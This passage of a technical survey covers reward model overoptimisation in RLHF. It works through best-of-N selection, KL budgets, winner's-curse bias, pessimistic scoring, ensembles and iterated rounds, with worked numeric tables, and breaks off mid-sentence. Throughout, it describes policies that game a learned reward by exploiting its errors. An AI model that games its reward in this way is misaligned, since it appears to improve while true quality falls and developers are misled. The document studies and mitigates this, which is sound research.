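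However, the damage depends on whether the policy moves towards the reward model's error, not just on how far it moves from the reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy. All three are worthless, but the reward model scores one of them 1 instead of 0. A policy that raises the overrated output's probability to 40% has a KL divergence of only 0.013, and its average score is 0.40 too high. A policy that puts 70% on one of the correctly scored outputs has a divergence of 0.28, but its average score is only 0.15 too high.

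### One reward model that helps first and another that harms at once

Wahi also constructs a prompt with only five possible responses, so that the effect of best-of-N can be calculated exactly. Reward model A overrates two rare responses, while reward model B overrates the most common response, which is worthless.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
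|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random response has an average true reward of 0.31. The next table follows from these numbers.

| N | Average score, A | True reward, A | Average score, B | True reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
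| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With A, selection at first replaces worthless responses with good ones. At N = 8, the highest-scored response is most often c, the best one. At N = 100, the draws almost always include d and often include e, so the winner is usually one of those and its true reward falls below that of a random response. With B, even a second draw makes the result worse, because it raises the chance of getting a.

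The average score rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell them apart. In an ordinary accuracy test on pairs of different responses from the reference policy, A orders 94% of pairs as the oracle would and B only 21%. The test therefore catches B, which does harm immediately, but misses A, which does harm later. A's mistakes all involve d or e, which appear in few test pairs but dominate the output at large N.

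Wahi obtained a similar pattern by reweighting the five responses directly, an idealised form of reinforcement learning. With A, the true reward rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 at the strongest optimisation tested. The example involves no language model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how large N can safely be in practice.

### Why held-out accuracy does not limit the loss

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. The outcome depends on a single quantity t, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. It rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to its maximum at t = t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin.

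For a reward model, t could be the length of an answer and the outcome its true reward, with a maximum of 1. If t₀ = 0.99, the fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 0.058 and orders 99% of random pairs correctly. But its highest score, 0.995, goes to the answer with t = 1, whose true reward is 0. Best-of-N approaches this answer gradually:

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward |
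|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A reward model that is wrong about one pair in a hundred thus loses nearly all the available reward at N = 1,000. Held-out accuracy weights errors by how often the reference policy produces the responses involved, and selecting the highest-scored response changes those frequencies. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model is already fitted to unlimited data and the cause is misspecification.

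Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any response by at most N, so the mean squared error of the scores over its output is at most N times the mean squared error over the reference policy's output. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 before selection, it is at most 0.4 for best-of-16 and 3.2 for best-of-1,000. This bound is reassuring for small N but too large to be useful for large N. Calculating it also requires knowing the error in rewards, which developers can calculate only with an artificial oracle. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because training can multiply the probability of a rare response by a million or more.

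Wahi gives another bound, based on KL divergence. If the score minus the true reward always lies in an interval of width M, optimisation can increase the average overstatement by at most M√(KL/2). With true rewards and scores between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2. The bound for best-of-16 is then 1.9, but the overstatement can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is much smaller.

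### How an accurate model can forecast a wholly illusory gain

The straight-line example is artificial, but the flawed practice it illustrates is common. Bastani and colleagues looked for *Management Science* articles from 2015 to 2024 that estimate a model from data, use it to choose decisions, and report how much those decisions would improve results. They found 55, and 53 of them evaluated the decisions with a model instead of actual outcomes. In many, the justification was the model's accuracy, stability across samples, or calibration.

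Some researchers also use sample splitting, in which they choose decisions with a model fitted to one part of the data and evaluate them with a model fitted to another. This removes the part of the curse that comes from random noise, because the second model's noise is independent of the first model's choices. It doesn't remove an error that both models share. In the straight-line example, two models fitted to separate halves of unlimited data are identical, so the second gives the same forecast of 0.995 as the first.

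Shared errors can arise even when the model class contains the true model. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which people's employment prospects depend on a characteristic x and not on where they live, but nearly everyone in the data was sent to the same city. The data can't show whether the effect of x is general or specific to that city. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, divides the effect equally between the two explanations. It still predicts accurately for the usual city, but it wrongly predicts that people with a low x would do better elsewhere. A second model fitted to new data divides the effect the same way and predicts the same false gain.

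They then simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, using published statistics to make the data realistic. They generated employment outcomes so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. They fitted models to 33,000 simulated refugees and used each model to assign 1,000 new ones. The method from an earlier study, based on boosted decision trees, predicted an employment gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false. The researchers note that a team behind one of the studies has since supported its gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

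A developer who evaluates an optimised policy with the reward model used to train it is likely to overestimate the policy's quality. Fitting a second reward model to held-out comparisons only partly fixes this, because both models can make the same error. If correct answers in the training data are nearly always long, two regularised reward models may each reward length as well as correctness, and so give a long wrong answer a fairly high score.

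The straight line has a small calibration error on average, but it is badly calibrated at the top. Answers with t above 0.99 score about 0.99 but have an average true reward of 0.5, which a test of the highest-scoring 1% would reveal. The error in the ridge example is harder to detect, because the predictions are nearly right for people in the data as a whole and wrong only for particular people in the rarer location. Similarly, a reward model's scores can be calibrated over all prompts but not for each one, and overall calibration is not enough because selection takes place within a prompt.

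Neither the simulation nor the theory shows how large the false gain would be for an actual reward model. The refugee simulation also can't show harm, because every assignment in it gives the same employment rate. In contrast, a policy trained on a faulty reward model can become worse than the reference policy.

Language model developers can test an optimised policy more easily than resettlement agencies can test a new assignment. Developers can sample responses from the policy and have people compare them with the reference policy's responses, which measures the gain without using the reward model. These judgments are noisy, but the responses were not selected for scoring well on them, so selection does not inflate the measured gain.

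A developer without new labels can reweight old ones. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) recommends this for held-out outcomes when the probabilities behind the original decisions are known. Each outcome is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For best-of-N, the weight is N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. The method needs a quality judgment for each response, such as whether it is correct. With N = 16, 1,000 judged responses carry about as much information as 121 drawn directly from best-of-16. With N = 1,000, they carry only about as much as two drawn directly from best-of-1,000. The method is therefore useful for mild selection but fails for strong selection, where an illusory gain is most likely.

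## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

A developer who cannot measure true reward under strong selection must decide in advance how large an N or how much KL divergence to allow. More preference data should justify a higher limit. Gao and colleagues looked for this relationship in 2022 but found only part of it, and Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for it in 2026.

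### The curves fitted in 2022

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Measured from the initial policy's average, it followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. α controls the early rise and β controls the later fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

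The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (Gao and colleagues' caption to the plot of predicted peaks gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the maximum.) Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence at the peak. The gain returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, N is about 150 at the peak and about 24 million when the gain returns to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they do not trust it for very small divergences.

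The best-of-N formula was chosen using values of N up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it still held when checked up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. That is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about as well. That quadratic is the best-of-N formula with a free constant, so these results give little reason to prefer one formula to the other.

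Both curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward for a single prompt can fluctuate. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, at −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, at 0.55. The last score is also an error in the gold model, since it is higher than the score for the right answer.

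### More data, more passes and a KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance, and optimising against them produced little improvement. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to reach this threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicted other internal results and may be peculiar to their set-up.

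A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, so the researchers tested whether the number of steps, rather than the amount of data, explained the results. The validation losses are listed below. Random guessing would give a loss of 0.693.

| Training | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

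The reward models in the last two rows were trained on the same total number of examples, counting repeats. Making four passes over the data did not change the gold reward after optimisation, but using four times as much data clearly raised it. At least near the threshold, the models were limited by the number of distinct comparisons rather than the amount of training.

More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β changed much less regularly with data size than with model size. So Gao and colleagues gave no formula for how much optimisation a given number of comparisons supports.

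In the same experiments, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, so a larger policy may not need a smaller KL budget, though only two sizes were compared. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A policy can move a long way from its starting point through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, so a KL budget measured with one method doesn't carry over to the other.

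A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would. The penalty also raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

### A ceiling with two limits

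Aouad and colleagues replace the language model with a simple selection task. There are n responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Someone compares M pairs of them. Later the policy has to choose a response, but each one is available only with probability p, independently of its reward and of the comparisons. The policy may use the comparisons, provided its KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores the rewards averages at most K. Its expected gain in true reward over μ is then at most

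σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so more comparisons don't raise the ceiling when K is smaller, and allowing more divergence doesn't raise it when the data term ln(1 + 2pM) is smaller.

Aouad and colleagues add the limit from M; the limit from K was already known. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the same limit of σ√(2K) whenever the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and notes that no algorithm can exceed it.

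The proof for K compares the policy with the reference policy. For any quantity f, the average of f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Take f to be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive t. Under the reference policy the choice has nothing to do with the rewards, so the chosen reward is an ordinary normal draw and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

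gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).

The proof for M counts responses. M pairs involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gains nothing. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best available response among those compared, or to settle for an average one if all of these are below average. On average at most 2pM compared responses are available. Write Z for the amount by which the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all these responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

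average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best t now gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

This argument does not depend on the labels. It would hold even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every response compared, so it does not account for noisy annotators or a badly fitted reward model. Labelling the same pairs again also does not raise the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the number of different responses.

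### What it takes to reach the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues show that the formula grows at the right rate by constructing a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of it. The M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking if the labels are noiseless. The policy takes a random group of at most e^K available responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one, which keeps the divergence to at most K.

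The constant factor is substantial. The construction ranks about √(2M) responses, while the ceiling allows for 2M known responses. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, about eight ranked responses are available on average. If K is large enough to choose among all of them, the expected gain is about 1.4σ, compared with a ceiling of 4.2σ. The theorem also requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, or at least 80,000 comparisons when p = 0.01.

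With labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, the policy ranks responses by their share of wins, and the proof subtracts an allowance for ranking mistakes. That allowance vanishes as M grows, but extremely slowly. If σ is 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the allowance falls below σ only at around 10^70 comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof uses a much weaker policy, which samples two responses and follows their label. The growth rate therefore holds under label noise in theory, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much optimisation a real noisy dataset supports. This looseness comes from the proof and is not evidence that learning from noisy labels is so slow.

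### Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using their 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and formed 300 separate pairs of responses to each. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. For each amount of data, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses in proportion to the exponential of their scores, which approximates the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

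They then fitted the peak gains at ten dataset sizes with a constant plus a multiple of √ln M, and did the same for three rival functions. These are the shares of variance explained (R²) in four of the ten settings:

| Reward model | Labels | Optimiser | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
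| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √ln M from ln M much less clearly. In all four settings with the smallest reward model, a paired test found no significant difference between the two, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. The test favoured √ln M for the two larger models with noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues summarise the fit as 97% to 99%, but that range excludes the runs with noisy labels, where the fit was about 95% to 96%.

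The two functions are hard to tell apart because √ln M is almost a straight line in ln M over this range. For dataset sizes spaced as in the experiment, either function explains 99.8% of the variance in the other. They differ more outside the range. Increasing the data from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement seen from 600 to 300,000 if √ln M is right, and 74% if ln M is right.

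The fits include a free constant that the theoretical ceiling lacks, and the ceiling's p is inside the logarithm. The fitted curves therefore test the shape of the growth, but they do not estimate p or check the height of the ceiling.

The numbers of comparisons, training steps and prompts also grew together in this experiment. Each training step used all 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest dataset gave the model one step on two prompts, and the largest gave it 500 steps on 1,000 prompts. The repeated-pass test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra steps alone would not have produced the improvement, though their models were different. The experiment does not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. A developer with one pair for each of 300,000 prompts has the same M as the largest run but far more varied data, and may see different growth.

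### From the ceiling to a KL budget

Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √ln M by only about 40%. The full formula also depends on p. The next table gives the data term in nats and the N at which best-of-N would reach that divergence.

| p | Data term, M = 600 | Equivalent N | Data term, M = 300,000 | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 3,300 | 13.3 | 1.6 million |
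| 0.01 | 2.6 | 34 | 8.7 | 16,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | below 2 | 4.1 | 165 |

With p = 0.01, chosen only for illustration, a developer with 600 comparisons has no reason to go beyond about best-of-34, because the ceiling stays at 2.3σ for any larger N. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling keeps rising until N is about 16,000, where it reaches 4.2σ. Once 2pM is well above 1, doubling the data adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the data term, and doubling N uses up the same amount, so doubling the data justifies at most doubling N. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 4%.

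These are upper limits on a sensible budget. At p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the construction that ranks √(2M) responses uses only about 2 nats, equivalent to best-of-20. So for that dataset the theory leaves the range between N = 20 and N = 16,000 open, even if p is known exactly.

The value of p is also unknown. Aouad and colleagues tested on new prompts, so none of the responses in the training comparisons was available to choose. Taken literally, the model then has p = 0 and predicts no gain. The gains they measured came from generalisation, which the model leaves out by making all rewards independent. One can keep the analogy by treating each "response" in the model as a kind of response, and p as the chance that a kind seen in training is usable for a new prompt. But a developer can't determine that chance from the dataset, and the table shows how much depends on it.

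A developer could estimate p by training reward models on several fractions of the data, having people judge the responses selected at various N, and finding where the gain stops growing. Suppose that with 50,000 comparisons it stops at around N = 150, or 4 nats. Setting ln(1 + 2pM) equal to 4 gives p ≈ 0.0005, and the formula then predicts that 200,000 comparisons would support an N of nearly 600. The theory does not prove that gains stop exactly where the two limits meet, so the developer should check the prediction on at least one other amount of data before relying on it. The estimate would also be an average over prompts, so it would be too high for those least like the training set.

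In reinforcement learning, a developer can stop training when the policy's divergence reaches the budget, or keep adjusting the penalty weight to hold the divergence near a target, which Kwa and colleagues note is common. The target has to be measured separately for reinforcement learning, which uses divergence less efficiently than best-of-N. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and took their preferences from a gold model, so neither the budget nor the growth rate has been tested on a policy trained with human labels.

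### Where the true reward starts to fall

The ceiling on the policy's gain never falls as K increases. In the selection model the score is the posterior mean, so a larger budget cannot lower the expected true reward of the best policy. Ordinary reward models do not guarantee this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the accuracy of standard best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rising and then falling as N grows. A KL budget equal to the data term may therefore already be past the peak.

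Finding the peak itself takes more information than the number of comparisons. If r(u) is the average true reward of responses that score higher than a share u of the reference policy's output, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the condition

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + N ln u)u^(N−1) du = 0,

which says that a slightly larger N would leave the expected true reward unchanged. In the earlier straight-line example, the solution is N = 14, even with unlimited data. Using the condition requires knowing r(u) near u = 1, where a developer has the fewest judged responses.

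The 2024 work on information-theoretic guarantees derives a falling curve by assuming that the reward model overestimates true reward by an amount that grows with divergence. The bound on the true gain then becomes σ√(2K) minus δ times a KL divergence. This resembles the best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with δ in the role of β. But the subtracted divergence is that of the policy that is optimal for the true reward, not the one being trained, and the theory doesn't determine how δ depends on the amount of data.

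In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a learned reward does worse than an uninformed policy if the learned reward contains too little information about the true one. Suppose the uninformed policy is worth 0.5, fully optimising an arbitrary reward is worth 0.01 after an allowance for its variance, and even the easiest outcome to bring about is attainable in only one environment in a million. Their bound then requires about 2.3 million bits for full optimisation to match the uninformed policy. Each preference label carries at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons.

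This bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, or at best identical within known groups, so it probably overstates how much data a model that can generalise would need. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent can improve on the uninformed policy by optimising some reward with arbitrarily little information, provided it optimises weakly enough. They don't say how weakly, so a developer can't derive a KL budget from the result.

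Kwa and colleagues also argue, without proving it, that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy held at a fixed divergence from the reference policy would probably end up no better than the reference policy. It can raise its average score by making a few exploits more extreme, and the most efficient way to offset the divergence they add is to give up some of the improvement in its ordinary responses.

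### Collecting the comparisons in rounds

All these results assume that the comparisons are fixed before optimisation starts. A developer can instead collect some, optimise the policy a little, and collect more on its new responses. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve implies that k rounds covering a total distance d gain βd ln k more than a single round covering the same distance, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

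Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. Overoptimisation shrank each round, but the gains tailed off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These results roughly agree with the logarithm, although Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula to their results.

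Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. By the fourth round, such a model has four times as much data as in the first, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data rather than the newer responses. They also tried keeping the dataset the same size by drawing equal shares from every round. The combination of this sampling and continuing from the previous round's policy did worst of all, but starting from an already overoptimised policy may have caused much of the harm. Restarting from the original policy in each round was more robust, but it discarded the earlier optimisation.

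## Correcting for reward model error during optimisation

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move, regardless of how well the preference data supports each response's score. Pessimism and ensembles lower the scores that the data supports poorly. Other methods refit the reward model as the policy moves, using importance weighting or fresh labels.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic developer ranks responses by the lowest reward that the data makes plausible. Zhu and colleagues worked out the details in 2023 for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. For a single prompt, the pessimistic score of response y is

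w·(φ(y) − v) − f·u(y), where u(y) = √((φ(y) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(y) − v)).

Here w is the vector of fitted weights, φ(y) holds the features of y, and v holds the features of some reference response. Σ is the average outer product of each training pair's feature difference with itself, and λI is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. The factor u(y) is large when few training pairs differ in the way that y differs from the reference response. Comparisons measure only differences between responses, so without subtracting v, the penalty could be very large for a feature that all responses share.

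The factor f is the bound on the fit's error from the earlier section,

f = C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where B limits the length of the weight vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, every fitted reward is within f·u(y) of the true one. The chosen response's true reward is then at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of the best response y*. That in turn is at most 2f·u(y*) below the true reward of y*, so

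loss of true reward ≤ 2f·u(y*).

The data therefore only has to cover the best response, not the bad ones. When responses are ranked by the plain fitted score, covering the best response is not enough, because the loss also depends on the uncertainty about whichever response ranks first. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor.

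In the three-response example, with response 1 as the reference, u is about 1 for response 2 and about 32 for response 3, which has only one label. If C = 1, δ = 0.05 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the penalties are about 0.4 and 12. Response 3's fitted reward can exceed response 1's by at most 2, so response 1 comes first even if it lost that one comparison.

The pessimistic score can need many more labels than the ordinary fit to rank a better response first. Suppose response 3 were really better than response 1 by 1. With the same settings, the pessimistic score would need about 155 labels on that pair before it ranked response 3 first, whereas the ordinary fit orders two such responses correctly 99% of the time with 25. The theory does not give the value of C, so a developer has to tune the size of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their algorithm may not be directly usable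 with a neural network, and they regard a KL penalty as a rough substitute.

### A supervised loss as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a form of pessimism that developers can apply to a language model. They imagine an adversary who picks the reward model after seeing the policy. The adversary minimises the log loss on the preference pairs plus η times the policy's score. This score is the policy's expected reward relative to a baseline policy, minus a KL penalty with weight β. Lowering a reward that the pairs determine raises the loss, but the adversary can freely lower rewards that the pairs leave uncertain. A policy that relies on responses with uncertain rewards therefore scores badly.

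Under some conditions, the best policy against this adversary is the one that minimises

DPO loss − ηβ × (average of ln π(y | x) over baseline responses).

The added term is an ordinary supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline. In the experiments, the baseline responses were the preferred responses in the dataset.

Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data consists of one label preferring a to b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that splits its output evenly between a and c is therefore a solution, though its true reward of 0.5 is below the reference policy's 0.675. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response moves all the probability to a. But under the Bradley–Terry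 model, an annotator would prefer b 38% of the time, and the combined loss would then move all the probability to b, for a true reward of 0.5. The supervised loss keeps the policy away from responses that aren't in the data, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

For the adversarial version, Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's true reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π by at most

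(√6·(1 + e^R)²·(c² + 1)·√(ln(N/δ)) + 4·KL(π, π₀)) / (4√n).

R is the largest possible reward, N measures the size of the reward model class, and c measures how much larger the error on π's responses can be than the error on the training pairs. Again, the training pairs need to cover only the responses of the policy one hopes to match. But the constants are so large that with R = 1, c = 1 and ln(N/δ) = 100, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, until there are about 29,000 pairs. The step from the adversary to the supervised loss also requires conditions on the model class that linear rewards meet but neural networks may not.

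Liu and colleagues applied the method to two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. They report that it reduced DPO's known side effect of making preferred responses less probable, and that it beat DPO on the training distribution and on two chat benchmarks. The method is easy to try because it adds only one term to the loss.

### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a developer can use the fitted rewards without pessimism if the objective includes a KL penalty. The penalty has weight 1/b, so a larger b permits more optimisation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward model gives each response between e^(−b) and e^b times its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces an overrated response 1% of the time and b = 2, the optimised policy produces it at most 7.4% of the time. Without the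 penalty, the optimised policy could produce it every time.

The fitted policy is within ε of the best achievable value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ 6b·e^(2b+1)·c·ln(N/δ)/ε.

In this formula, N is the number of candidate reward models, and c is the largest ratio of a pair's probability under the reference policy to its probability in the data. The printed definition uses the responses actually in the dataset, which would make c infinite for free text, so it makes sense only if it refers to the distribution that produced them. The required number of pairs grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the pessimistic bounds.

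This is consistent with the 2023 result that plain estimates can fail at every sample size, because the two papers measure success differently. Zhu and colleagues measure only true reward and compare the policy with the best response. Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the true reward and compare the policy with the best policy under that penalty, which is close to the reference policy. Their result also requires data that covers everything the reference policy produces, while pessimism requires coverage only of good responses. Both papers assume that the true reward belongs to the model class.

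The strength of the plain estimate's guarantee depends heavily on b. Without any optimisation, the reference policy is already within b/8 of the best penalised value, so a guarantee is useful only if ε is well below b/8. The next table uses ε = b/80, c = 1 and ln(N/δ) = 100.

| b | Largest KL divergence of the optimal policy | Largest possible gain | Pairs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 nats | 0.125 | 960,000 |
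| 2 | 0.5 nats | 0.25 | 7.1 million |
| 4 | 2 nats | 0.5 | 390 million |

Correcting the constant discussed earlier would make these numbers several times larger. They come from a proof, so real fits may need far less, but they suggest the theorem is most relevant to light optimisation. Best-of-16 already has a divergence of 1.84 nats.

Existing experiments by Wu and colleagues do not settle whether plain or pessimistic estimates are better. Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with six possible responses in which new labels kept arriving, and compared the plain estimate with optimistic ones, which favour uncertain responses to learn about them. The plain estimate did almost as well as the optimistic ones.

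### Ensembles

Developers often estimate a neural reward model's uncertainty by fitting several models and measuring how much they disagree. They can then optimise the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues (2023) proposed combining ensembles with conservative scoring, as in the last two options. According to Wolf and colleagues, they found that simply averaging the scores brought little improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. As Afrin and Shihab (2026) summarise in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward model training, and that some failures were common to every member.

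A simple model explains why disagreement misses such failures. Suppose each member's error on a response is s + eⱼ, where s is common to all members and eⱼ is particular to member j. With J members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(s) + Var(e)/J, and

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(e).

The shared error s appears only in the first formula. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the members agree perfectly, and averaging leaves the error unchanged. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores can detect this error, because adding any quantity h to a response's true quality and subtracting h from every member's error leaves all the scores the same.

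They measured the overlap among evaluators from several model families and found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If all four had equal error variance, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.56. The next table applies this correlation to the earlier best-of-16 example, in which a single reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly.

| Reward models averaged | Variance of the error | Winner's average true reward |
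|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.25 |
| Four, correlation 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| Any large number, correlation 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.58 |

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned evaluator. Any independent noise in that reference evaluator looks like an error shared by all the evaluators being tested, which makes them seem more alike than they are. Using two reference evaluators with independent errors would remove this distortion. But the scores of the two they tried had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one measured quality poorly there.

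A cleaner test used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and evaluators chose among them. On the 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score from an ensemble of five evaluators gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single evaluator, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. Using the lowest of the five scores or penalising disagreement found a correct answer to one more problem than the plain average, a difference well within chance. The ensemble's clearest benefit was that the scores of its chosen answers were less inflated.

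Disagreement gives some information about which predictions are wrong. In the ensemble that Formenti and colleagues trained, a randomly chosen error showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. But the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of the errors, so penalising disagreement would leave most errors in place.

Wolf and colleagues tried ensembles across repeated rounds of RLHF, averaging the outputs of the reward models from all the rounds so far. This did not significantly improve on using the latest model alone. Averaging the models' weights, which gives a single model that takes less compute to run, did about as well. When they increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, the average and the lowest score both improved considerably, so the lack of a significant improvement from ensembles may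 not apply to larger models.

### Importance weighting

The off-policy correction that Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025 refits the reward model to the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy π is likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

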